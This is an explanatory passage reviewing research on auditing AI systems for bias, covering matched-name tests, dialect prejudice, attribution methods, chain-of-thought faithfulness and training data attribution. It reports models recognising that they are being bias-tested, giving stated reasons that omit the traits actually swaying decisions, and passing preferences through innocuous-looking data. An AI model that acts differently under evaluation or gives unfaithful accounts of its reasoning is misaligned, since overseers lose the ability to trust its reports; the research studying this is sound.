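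Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, consumer loans and emergency triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being first in a list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, which was at least about as large as any effect they measured for race.

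They also tested their method by planting disparities of known size in the results. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage, so the finding of no difference in lending is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem.

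Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex through labels or names. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the pain ratings differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale. They were less sure about opioids, because in the first of their two studies, which covered four models, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

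The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. An earlier audit by Young and Matthews looks more worrying, since changing a patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of triage answers from five commercial models. They note that audits rarely compare such figures with the noise floor, so some of the disagreement between medical studies may be noise.

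### Race in the way a person writes

A model can show little bias when a prompt names a group but be biased when the prompt contains that group's speech. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard English. For example, one version of a tweet begins "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The researchers asked 12 models what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

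When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it most strongly associated with them included "intelligent", "ambitious" and "brilliant". The adjectives it most strongly associated with writers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect writers and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect writers and 22.8% of the others.

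Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against non-standard text couldn't adequately explain the results. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 produced much more positive associations when prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, but its associations with the dialect hadn't significantly improved.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found dialect bias in three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time. They grew when it was given both versions together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. Labeling the dialect didn't remove the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased the bias in two of the three models.

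*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with texts in seven dialects. The models had to match two writers, one of whom used dialect, to two jobs, such as psychiatrist and farmworker. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job needing less education more than 95% of the time. A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, so the gap could be much smaller for a model that sees one applicant at a time. Naming the dialect usually increased the bias here too. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, because naming a dialect isn't the same as naming a race, and Bui and colleagues say safety work has focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect.

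Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several demographic signals in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured White users. An auditor who tests only names therefore learns rather little about how a model treats people who reveal their race in other ways.

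### Class, context and models that recognise a test

Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate race from class. If a model marks down Lakisha, it may be responding partly to an assumption that she is poor. An auditor could check for this by comparing names with similar class associations, or by stating race outright, though this may prompt the model to answer more carefully.

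The form of the test can also reveal its purpose to the model. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, then asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases the models described it as a fairness or bias test. The models had also ranked the candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. When the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications, only 2% of answers mentioned a fairness test.

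Tests with short prompts may not predict how a model behaves in a real product, which can include a system prompt, company documents and a cut-off set by the employer. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that a hospital uses.

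### What caused the response to the signal

If an auditor changes only the name and the output changes by more than the noise floor, the name caused the change. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access lets auditors attribute evidence to the system more conclusively than other kinds of access do. They accept that it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

A matched test also cannot show why the model learned to respond to the signal. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that dialect prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of Black speech, and that developers filter out open racism but not dialect prejudice. Another possible source is reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that the reward models it tested generally preferred answers in mainstream English, even when the prompts were in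 African American Language. Either cause could produce the same result in a matched test. Telling them apart would require changing the training data or the reward model and training again.

### When the trait is not an input

A matched test can also miss a disparity completely. The toy hiring model would pass any test that changed only applicants' sex, because sex isn't one of its inputs. Yet with weights of (1, −3) it rejects 80% of the women and 10% of the men with six years' experience.

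To find such a disparity, an auditor needs outcome data, meaning records of decisions about real people that include each person's group. Comparing error rates also requires knowing the right answer for each person, such as whether a defendant later reoffended. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) describes how the newsroom ProPublica used such records to study a risk score in US courts. The score was about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, but among those who didn't reoffend, it rated a far larger share of Black defendants as high-risk.

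As in Rotterdam, such records may not show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference between the groups. Barocas and colleagues say outsiders can find it very hard to tell.

Companies may also hand over poor data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated how this affects an audit. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York. They then compared the racial disparities they measured with full data to those they measured with worse data.

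Simple tables of right and wrong predictions for each group gave good estimates even with the random noise that organisations sometimes add to protect people's privacy. With more than 5,000 people in the data, the estimates could stay reliable even when the noise shifted each count by about 20 on average. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied entirely on tables like these to investigate a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits.

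Small samples of individual records were more misleading. In one case, the reoffending model disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed a disadvantage for White people. Larger disparities rarely appeared reversed, but estimates of their size from small samples could still be badly wrong.

Missing input columns mattered when auditors had to run the model themselves. Removing unimportant inputs made little difference, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditors. If the company had already supplied the model's predictions, removing inputs did not harm the comparison between groups.

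Auditors without the predictions or the model had to train a copy. For the reoffending model, they would have needed about 160% more data for dependable results. A copy of a deep network could also show a different disparity from the original, even if it were trained with the same code and data.

An auditor can rely on a table only for the comparisons that someone chose to include. A table of results by sex would reveal the toy model's disparity, but the auditor would need the individual records, including the club column, to discover that club membership caused it.

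## Explanations of single decisions

Matched tests and outcome tables are most useful to someone who already suspects a particular trait or proxy. A rejected applicant usually has only her own decision to examine and doesn't know which of her details counted against her. Feature attribution might identify them by assigning each input a share of the credit or blame for that output. If a language model made the decision, she could also ask it to explain the decision in words.

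### Sharing out a score

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give this formula for the share of input j:

φ(j) = sum over all J of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

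J is any set of the d inputs that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of inputs in J. The term v(J) is the average score if we fix the inputs in J at this applicant's values and let the others vary as they do among all applicants. The fraction is the share of possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v from fixing j, if we fix the inputs one at a time in a random order.

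Suppose the toy hiring model, with weights of 1 for years of experience and −3 for club membership, receives applicants who average five years' experience. As before, 80% of the women and 10% of the men belong to the club, so with equal numbers of women and men, 45% of applicants are members. Members and non-members have the same spread of experience. The average score is 5 − 3 × 0.45 = 3.65. A member with six years' experience scores 6 − 3 = 3 and fails.

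| Inputs fixed at her values | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.65 |
| Experience only | 4.65 |
| Membership only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

Fixing her experience raises the average score by 1 whether it is fixed first (from 3.65 to 4.65) or second (from 2 to 3), so its share is +1. The share for membership is −1.65 in either order. Adding both shares to the average gives her score: 3.65 + 1 − 1.65 = 3.

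This answer is helpful, because she may never have suspected that the club mattered. But the answer doesn't include sex, and she would have to know that eight in nine members are women to connect the club with sex.

The −1.65 is also easy to misread as the full effect of her membership. A non-member with her experience would score 6, so membership lowered her score by 3 points. The attribution is smaller because it compares her with the average applicant, whose score already includes 45% of the penalty. If every applicant belonged to the club, her membership would get an attribution of zero, even though the model would still subtract 3 points for it.

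Researchers have often expected too much of attribution scores. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) found seven recurring claims in 175 articles, many of them vague about how an explanation would improve fairness. They point out that a low attribution for a protected trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for groups to get positive results at equal rates, though some articles treated it as a guarantee.

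The toy model shows why. If sex were a third input with a weight of zero, its attribution would be zero for everyone, but the gap in rejection rates would remain. If the model instead added 3 points for women, sex would get a large attribution, but the gap among applicants with six years' experience would shrink from 70 percentage points to 10, with men now doing worse. (Men might reasonably object to that model.)

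Deck and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider can produce explanations that conceal a model's reliance on a protected trait.

### Gradients and saliency maps

Another approach measures how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. This is a gradient, like the ones used in training, but taken with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. For every applicant in the toy model, it is 1 for experience and −3 for membership.

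Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, measured the gradient for the protected trait. Nobody has a record of which individual predictions are unfair, so they counted a prediction as unfair if an ordinary model and one trained for fairness disagreed about it, which they call a crude approximation. Those predictions had higher gradients on average, but the gradient identified them only modestly well. The gradient also can't detect a proxy, and it can't be calculated for text or images, where no single input records a person's race or sex.

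For images, gradient methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Integrated Gradients, one refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image.

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels could memorise them, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

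Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed when the weights became random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that finds outlines in a picture without training.

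A saliency map for a model that rates video interviews might highlight an applicant's headscarf. If the same method also highlights the headscarf when the network's weights are random, the map may show only that the headscarf has sharp edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the tests depend on the images. When the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that someone can read the map correctly.

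### What an explanation implies about other inputs

People usually want to learn from an explanation what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether she would have passed without the club. Anyone who knows the weights can work this out for the toy formula, but it gets harder once the inputs interact.

In the version of the toy model with an extra node, club membership lowers the score by three points at six years' experience and has no effect at nine. Suppose half the applicants have six years and half have nine, and half of each group are members. A member with nine years scores 9, the same as a non-member with nine years, but her membership gets a Shapley value of −0.375. The value is negative because fixing membership before experience lowers the average score, since members with six years score low. Fixing it after experience changes nothing. If the model gave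 members with six years 0 instead of 3, the Shapley value of her membership would double to −0.75, although the scores of everyone with nine years would stay the same.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a general proof of this difficulty for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average or baseline output. Second, if a model only adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's attribution must depend only on that input's contribution.

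Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any such method, every combination of an attribution and a behaviour near a given applicant occurs in some fairly simple model. Their proof, like the example, changes the model far from the applicant, which changes the attribution but leaves her own prospects the same. Someone with only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the input matters at all.

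Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary models, because a proof about every possible model doesn't show how often the methods mislead people about ordinary ones. They trained ten networks with different random seeds on each dataset and compared the attributions with how the outputs changed when the inputs were changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as a guess. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed, for example in a matched test.

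Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation lets us rule out about a model. If we know only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, a SHAP explanation for one applicant rules out nothing about how the model treats any sample of other applicants, and collecting a thousand explanations doesn't help. If we know that the tree has at most four levels, for example, the explanation does narrow things down. This standard is demanding because it concerns what someone can conclude for certain, and an uncertain hint can still be useful. Günther and colleagues say the methods are useful for exploring data or debugging code, but they object to relying on them in legal or other high-stakes settings unless the explanation comes with a guarantee about how simple the model is. Their results cover tables of data, not text or images.

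When two inputs carry much the same information, chance can also affect which one ranks as more important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of inputs by average importance across many decisions. They proved that if two inputs are interchangeable, retraining with a new random seed can reverse their order up to half the time. In their example, a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income might name income as the main reason for refusals after one training run and the ratio after the next. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

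This matters especially for proxies, which by definition overlap with other information. An auditor might find that the club affected the decision in one version of a model but not in another. Both SHAP results would be correct, because the two versions use the inputs differently. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. The average is a more stable description of what the training procedure produces, but it doesn't describe the one model that rejected a particular applicant.

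Different explanation methods may give different reasons for the same output of a model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that explanations can match the model less closely for some groups than for others, so the people with the most reason to question a decision may get the least accurate explanations.

### Using attributions to find leads

The best evidence in favour of attribution comes from hate speech detection. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that label online comments as toxic or not. They looked at the attributions for words that name a group, such as "black" or "Muslim", then swapped in another group and measured how much the model's probability changed.

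The better methods were good at finding the predictions that depended on the group. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, made about comments that mention race. They flagged the half with the largest attributions for racial words. Swapping the group changed the probability by about 5 percentage points on average in the flagged half, and by less than 0.1 points in the other half.

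Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models, where measuring the effect of swaps on a few hundred comments worked better. The experiment also covered only words that name a group, so it doesn't show that an attribution would reveal a proxy nobody had thought of.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the size of the attributions alone did not identify which decisions had changed. Its method alters the inputs that are likely proxies and observes the effect, but someone must first separate those inputs from legitimate qualifications.

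### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for high-stakes decisions to use models that are readable by design instead of black-box models explained after the fact. Günther and colleagues quote her view that such after-the-fact explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would amount to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs.

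The toy formula is readable in this sense, and the French benefits score more or less is too. Additive models, which have a separate curve for each input and add up the results, are also readable. For these models, Shapley values recover each input's contribution exactly, relative to its average contribution, so attribution is most accurate for models that people could have read without it.

A readable model may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often. In fraud detection, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) suggests that readable models may suit firms that want the lowest compliance risk, even if these models catch somewhat less fraud. Reading a model also does not settle whether it is fair, as the French score showed. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) adds that a complete explanation of an accurate model would usually be too much for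 a person to follow, even if the model were a readable type.

The more serious reply to Rudin is that readable models work less well on images, speech and free text than on tables. In a table, "years of experience" means the same thing for every applicant, so a person can judge whether its weight is sensible. A single pixel or a hundredth of a second of sound has no such fixed meaning, and the word "Paris" in a CV could be a city or a first name. A model has to combine many such fragments to get anything useful to weigh. Deep networks are good at this because they learn the combinations themselves, but that also makes them hard for people to read. An employer could have a language model turn each CV into a table and then score the table with a readable formula. The scoring would be easy to check, but the language model might still describe the same career differently for a woman and a man.

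### Reasons in a language model's own words

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language that comes before the answer. This passage may not accurately record how the model reached the answer. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and an input can influence both the passage and the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

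Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could give stereotyped answers and justify them on unrelated grounds. Sometimes the reasoning reveals the stereotype. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) examined questions that the text doesn't answer, such as whether a grandfather or his granddaughter was uncomfortable using a phone to book a taxi. It identified two patterns behind wrong answers, in which the reasoning either repeated a stereotype or introduced irrelevant information.

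Asking a model to check for bias isn't a reliable substitute for attributions. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B which of the 4,000 hate speech predictions relied on bias or stereotypes, it flagged only 86. Swapping the group affected those 86 less than the predictions it had not flagged. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, but not as well as the attributions.

### Biases that models don't mention

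*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for traits that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. The search needs only black-box access to the model and doesn't require a list of candidate traits in advance.

The search first sorts a set of applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It also proposes how to make an application show more or less of each concept, so that a program can produce two versions of every application. Another language model checks whether the two versions differ in any other way, and this check removed 42% of the proposed concepts.

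Next, the search discards concepts that the tested model openly uses, meaning those that appear as a justification in more than 30% of its ordinary answers. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as a justification, but calling it "not a factor" does.

The search tests the remaining concepts in stages, using more applications each time. At each stage, it applies McNemar's test to the paired decisions, correcting for the number of concepts. It also drops a concept if more than 30% of the reasons given in the pairs with different outcomes cite it. It stops early when the evidence is already strong, or when a concept has almost no chance of reaching significance.

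Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview candidates for a software job (1,336 applications), whether to approve loans (2,500) and whether to admit students to a university (1,500). The table lists the biases that passed every stage.

| Task | Which applicants did better | Models affected | Difference in success rate, percentage points |
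| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with signs of being Black, mainly names | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
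| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every bias concerning sex favoured women, and every one concerning race or ethnicity favoured the minority. Researchers had already found gender and race effects in the same hiring data by hand. Nobody had specified Spanish, English proficiency or formal writing for the search to test. English proficiency and formal writing could easily act as proxies for national origin or class, though a lender might defend using them. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which biases are unfair.

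One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed those same debts. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across all the pairs in which a difference in religion went with a different decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

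That pair alone can't prove much, because each version of an application got only one response, and the decision in a borderline case can change by chance. Suppose 100 pairs have different outcomes, 70 in favour of one religion and 30 in favour of the other. The surplus of 40 is good evidence that religion matters, but the other 60 differences could all be due to chance. If so, explanations of those decisions that don't mention religion leave nothing out. The search is therefore better at showing that a trait affects decisions overall than that a particular explanation is false.

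Some of the effects are also uncertain in size. For about a third of the detected biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The search seems fairly dependable. Arcuschin and colleagues used a system prompt to give a Gemma model known biases, telling it to hide some and state others. The search found 85% of the hidden biases, always with the right direction, and correctly discarded all the stated ones. In five runs on the same loan task, it found a gender bias every time and a bias about English four times.

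An empty result doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. The search found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because Grok's answers mention demographics so often. For one concept related to race, race came up in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's admissions answers cited diversity in an applicant's favour, while its loan answers described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counts even a statement like this as a mention and may discard the concept, so it can miss a trait that affects a model's decisions when the model's answers call it irrelevant. It also can't find a bias that the first language model didn't propose.

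Training a model to reason at length didn't obviously make its stated reasons more complete. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned biases in its loan decisions as a related model without that training. Searching for unmentioned biases also can't show why a trait affects a decision. That would require causal study of the model's internal activity.

Despite these faults, both kinds of explanation are an easy source of hypotheses. An attribution can pick out one input from hundreds, and if the model has already written a chain of thought, an auditor can read it without running the model again. One of Grok's answers described an applicant called Shanice as a "likely underrepresented minority based on name". That doesn't establish that her name affected the decision, but it gives an auditor a reason to change the name in the next test.

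## Tracing an output to training data

A matched test can show that a model gives lower scores to members of a certain club, but not where the model learned to do so. Training data attribution is a way to look for the source in the training examples, usually by trying to identify those whose removal before training would have changed the output.

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers remove one example, train the model again with everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. For Rotterdam's model, that would take 12,707 training runs, one for each past investigation in its data. For a language model, it could take billions, one for each document. Removing one example at a time can also miss the cause, because if ten similar records all led the model to learn the same penalty, removing any one may change almost nothing.

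### Estimating a removal without retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics to estimate the effect of removing a training example, using only the finished model and its training data.

Suppose the toy hiring model's weight for experience stays at 1, and training learns only w2, the effect of club membership. The records cover five club members with six years' experience. Recruiters gave four of them a 3 and one a 6. The average squared error is lowest when w2 is −2.4, so a new applicant with the same experience and membership scores 3.6 and fails.

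At that value, the gradients of the five examples cancel out. Each 3 contributes 2 × (3.6 − 3) = 1.2, and the 6 contributes 2 × (3.6 − 6) = −4.8. Removing one of the 3s leaves a total of −1.2, which is −0.24 when divided by the original five examples. The gradient rises by 2 for every 1 added to w2, so w2 has to rise by about 0.24 / 2 = 0.12 to bring the gradient back to zero. Retraining without that 3 would raise w2 by 0.15. The estimate is a little low because it still divides by five when only four examples remain, but this error would be tiny with thousands of examples.

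The general formula for removing an example z is:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

n is the number of training examples, and θ stands for all the trained weights. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which was 1.2 in the example. H, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every weight, showing how each part of the average gradient changes as each weight moves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the missing gradient into an estimated shift in the weights, just as dividing by 2 did above. ∇f(θ) measures how fast the output changes with each weight. In the example it is 1, so the applicant's score rises by 0.12.

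The formula assumes that the effects of removing records add up, so it predicts that removing all four 3s would raise her score only to 3.6 + 4 × 0.12 = 4.08. Her score would actually rise to 6, and she would pass. Removing three of them would leave her at 4.5, still a fail, so the four records together caused her rejection, but no single one did.

Deep networks violate more basic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the derivation requires training to have reached a unique best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse, and without one the formula gives no answer. The same problem would arise with the toy records that the weights (1, −3) and (0.5, 0) fit equally well.

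Researchers simplify H and add a small "damping" term so that it has an inverse, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the result describes a kind of training that penalises the model for moving away from its current predictions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, compares it to fine-tuning the finished model a little more, rather than retraining from the start. A rejected applicant would normally want to know about retraining from the start.

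### Checking the estimates

Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers. For deep networks, researchers often remove many random subsets of the data, retrain after each removal, and use rank correlation to compare the outputs the method predicted with those of the retrained models. A correlation of 1 means the method put the results in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

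*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate how giving each example slightly more weight would have changed the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the data and comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. Earlier methods had a correlation of about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

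MAGIC also keeps the starting weights and the order of examples fixed, so it estimates how removing training examples would have changed this particular model, whereas earlier methods estimate the average effect of retraining across seeds. However, MAGIC must replay the original training run, and explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs by replaying training for combinations of them, but the largest language model they tested had only 92 million parameters.

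Different methods can also disagree about the same data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared two closely related methods, whose scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Both sides in a discrimination case would have a motive to do that.

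### Gender bias in newspaper articles

The early demonstration that attribution could trace social bias was *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018). A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Brunet and colleagues trained embeddings on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and measured whether science words were closer to male words than arts words were:

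association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

bias = (average association of science words − average association of arts words) / standard deviation across all these words

The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The bias averaged 1.14 before any removals.

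Removing one article usually had less effect than changing the random seed, so the researchers removed sets of between 10 and 10,000 articles and retrained several times. The predicted changes in bias closely matched the actual changes, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Across the *Times* and a second collection of text from Wikipedia, 38 of the 40 sets chosen by the method changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. Removing 0.07% of the *Times* articles reversed the bias.

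Many of the articles that increased the bias were ordinary reports, such as "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men. Someone searching the archive for sexist writing would probably have overlooked it. Another article increased the bias even though it announced an astronomy event run by a women's science group. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words used to measure the bias.

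The measure made large effects easier to get, because a few articles could shift rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers". But removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias also cut the bias in word2vec, a different kind of embedding, from 1.35 to 0.11. It is unclear whether this success carries over to deep networks, because Brunet and colleagues could treat each word's numbers separately, which split the Hessian into small blocks, and a deep network's weights can't be separated so neatly.

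### From word embeddings to larger models

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) examines whether a network's prediction for a person would have changed if a few people in its training data had received different labels, such as "good credit" instead of "bad credit". The method ranks the labels most likely to affect the prediction, changes some of them, and retrains the network to see whether the prediction changes.

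On four larger datasets, changing at most 0.1% of the training labels reversed 9% to 22% of the predictions tested. On a smaller German credit dataset, an exhaustive search found 38 of 182 predictions that could each be reversed by changing a single label, and the study's method found all 38. On another small dataset, standard influence functions took about one to 70 hours per person, before any retraining.

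This is close to what a rejected applicant wants, but it doesn't show that the original labels were biased. If the decision on her loan depended on whether a similar man was recorded as repaying his, someone still has to find out whether he did. Some of the predictions may also have been fragile already, since randomly chosen changes reversed 2.5% to 7.5% of those on the larger datasets.

For language models, researchers have mostly studied whole sources of text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 billion-parameter models trained with the same settings on different mixtures of data. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, to a version with the stereotype reversed. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

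Removing Reddit from one mixture of training data moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mixture of two text collections scored 63.49% on one test, higher than models trained on either collection alone (60.97% and 61.92%), so the bias of a mixture isn't simply the average of its parts.

These comparisons used one training run per mixture. Across ten seeds of a smaller model, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points, although the overall score on the same test varied by only 3.94. Some of the apparent effects of data could therefore be due to chance.

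Yahia and colleagues also found that models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. If models learn stereotypes from patterns spread across millions of pages, a stereotyped output may not be traceable to a few documents. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that fairness researchers still can't predict which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want.

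### Finding the same words in the data

A quicker approach is to search the training data for the words in an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of language models with openly released training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion word-pieces in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each point in an answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the data. It keeps the passages made up of the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and answer.

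Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. A phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written the same sentence even if none of the documents shown had been in its training data. The text that mattered most might also have used different words, as some of the influential *Times* articles did. A word search is almost useless when a hiring model's whole output is "No". The tool can still help when a chatbot repeats a distinctive slur or false claim, because it gives an investigator specific documents to remove in a retraining test.

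### Data that looks harmless

Inspecting the training data, like inspecting the code, can fail to reveal why a model produces an output. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could pass a preference on to another model through data that seemed unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

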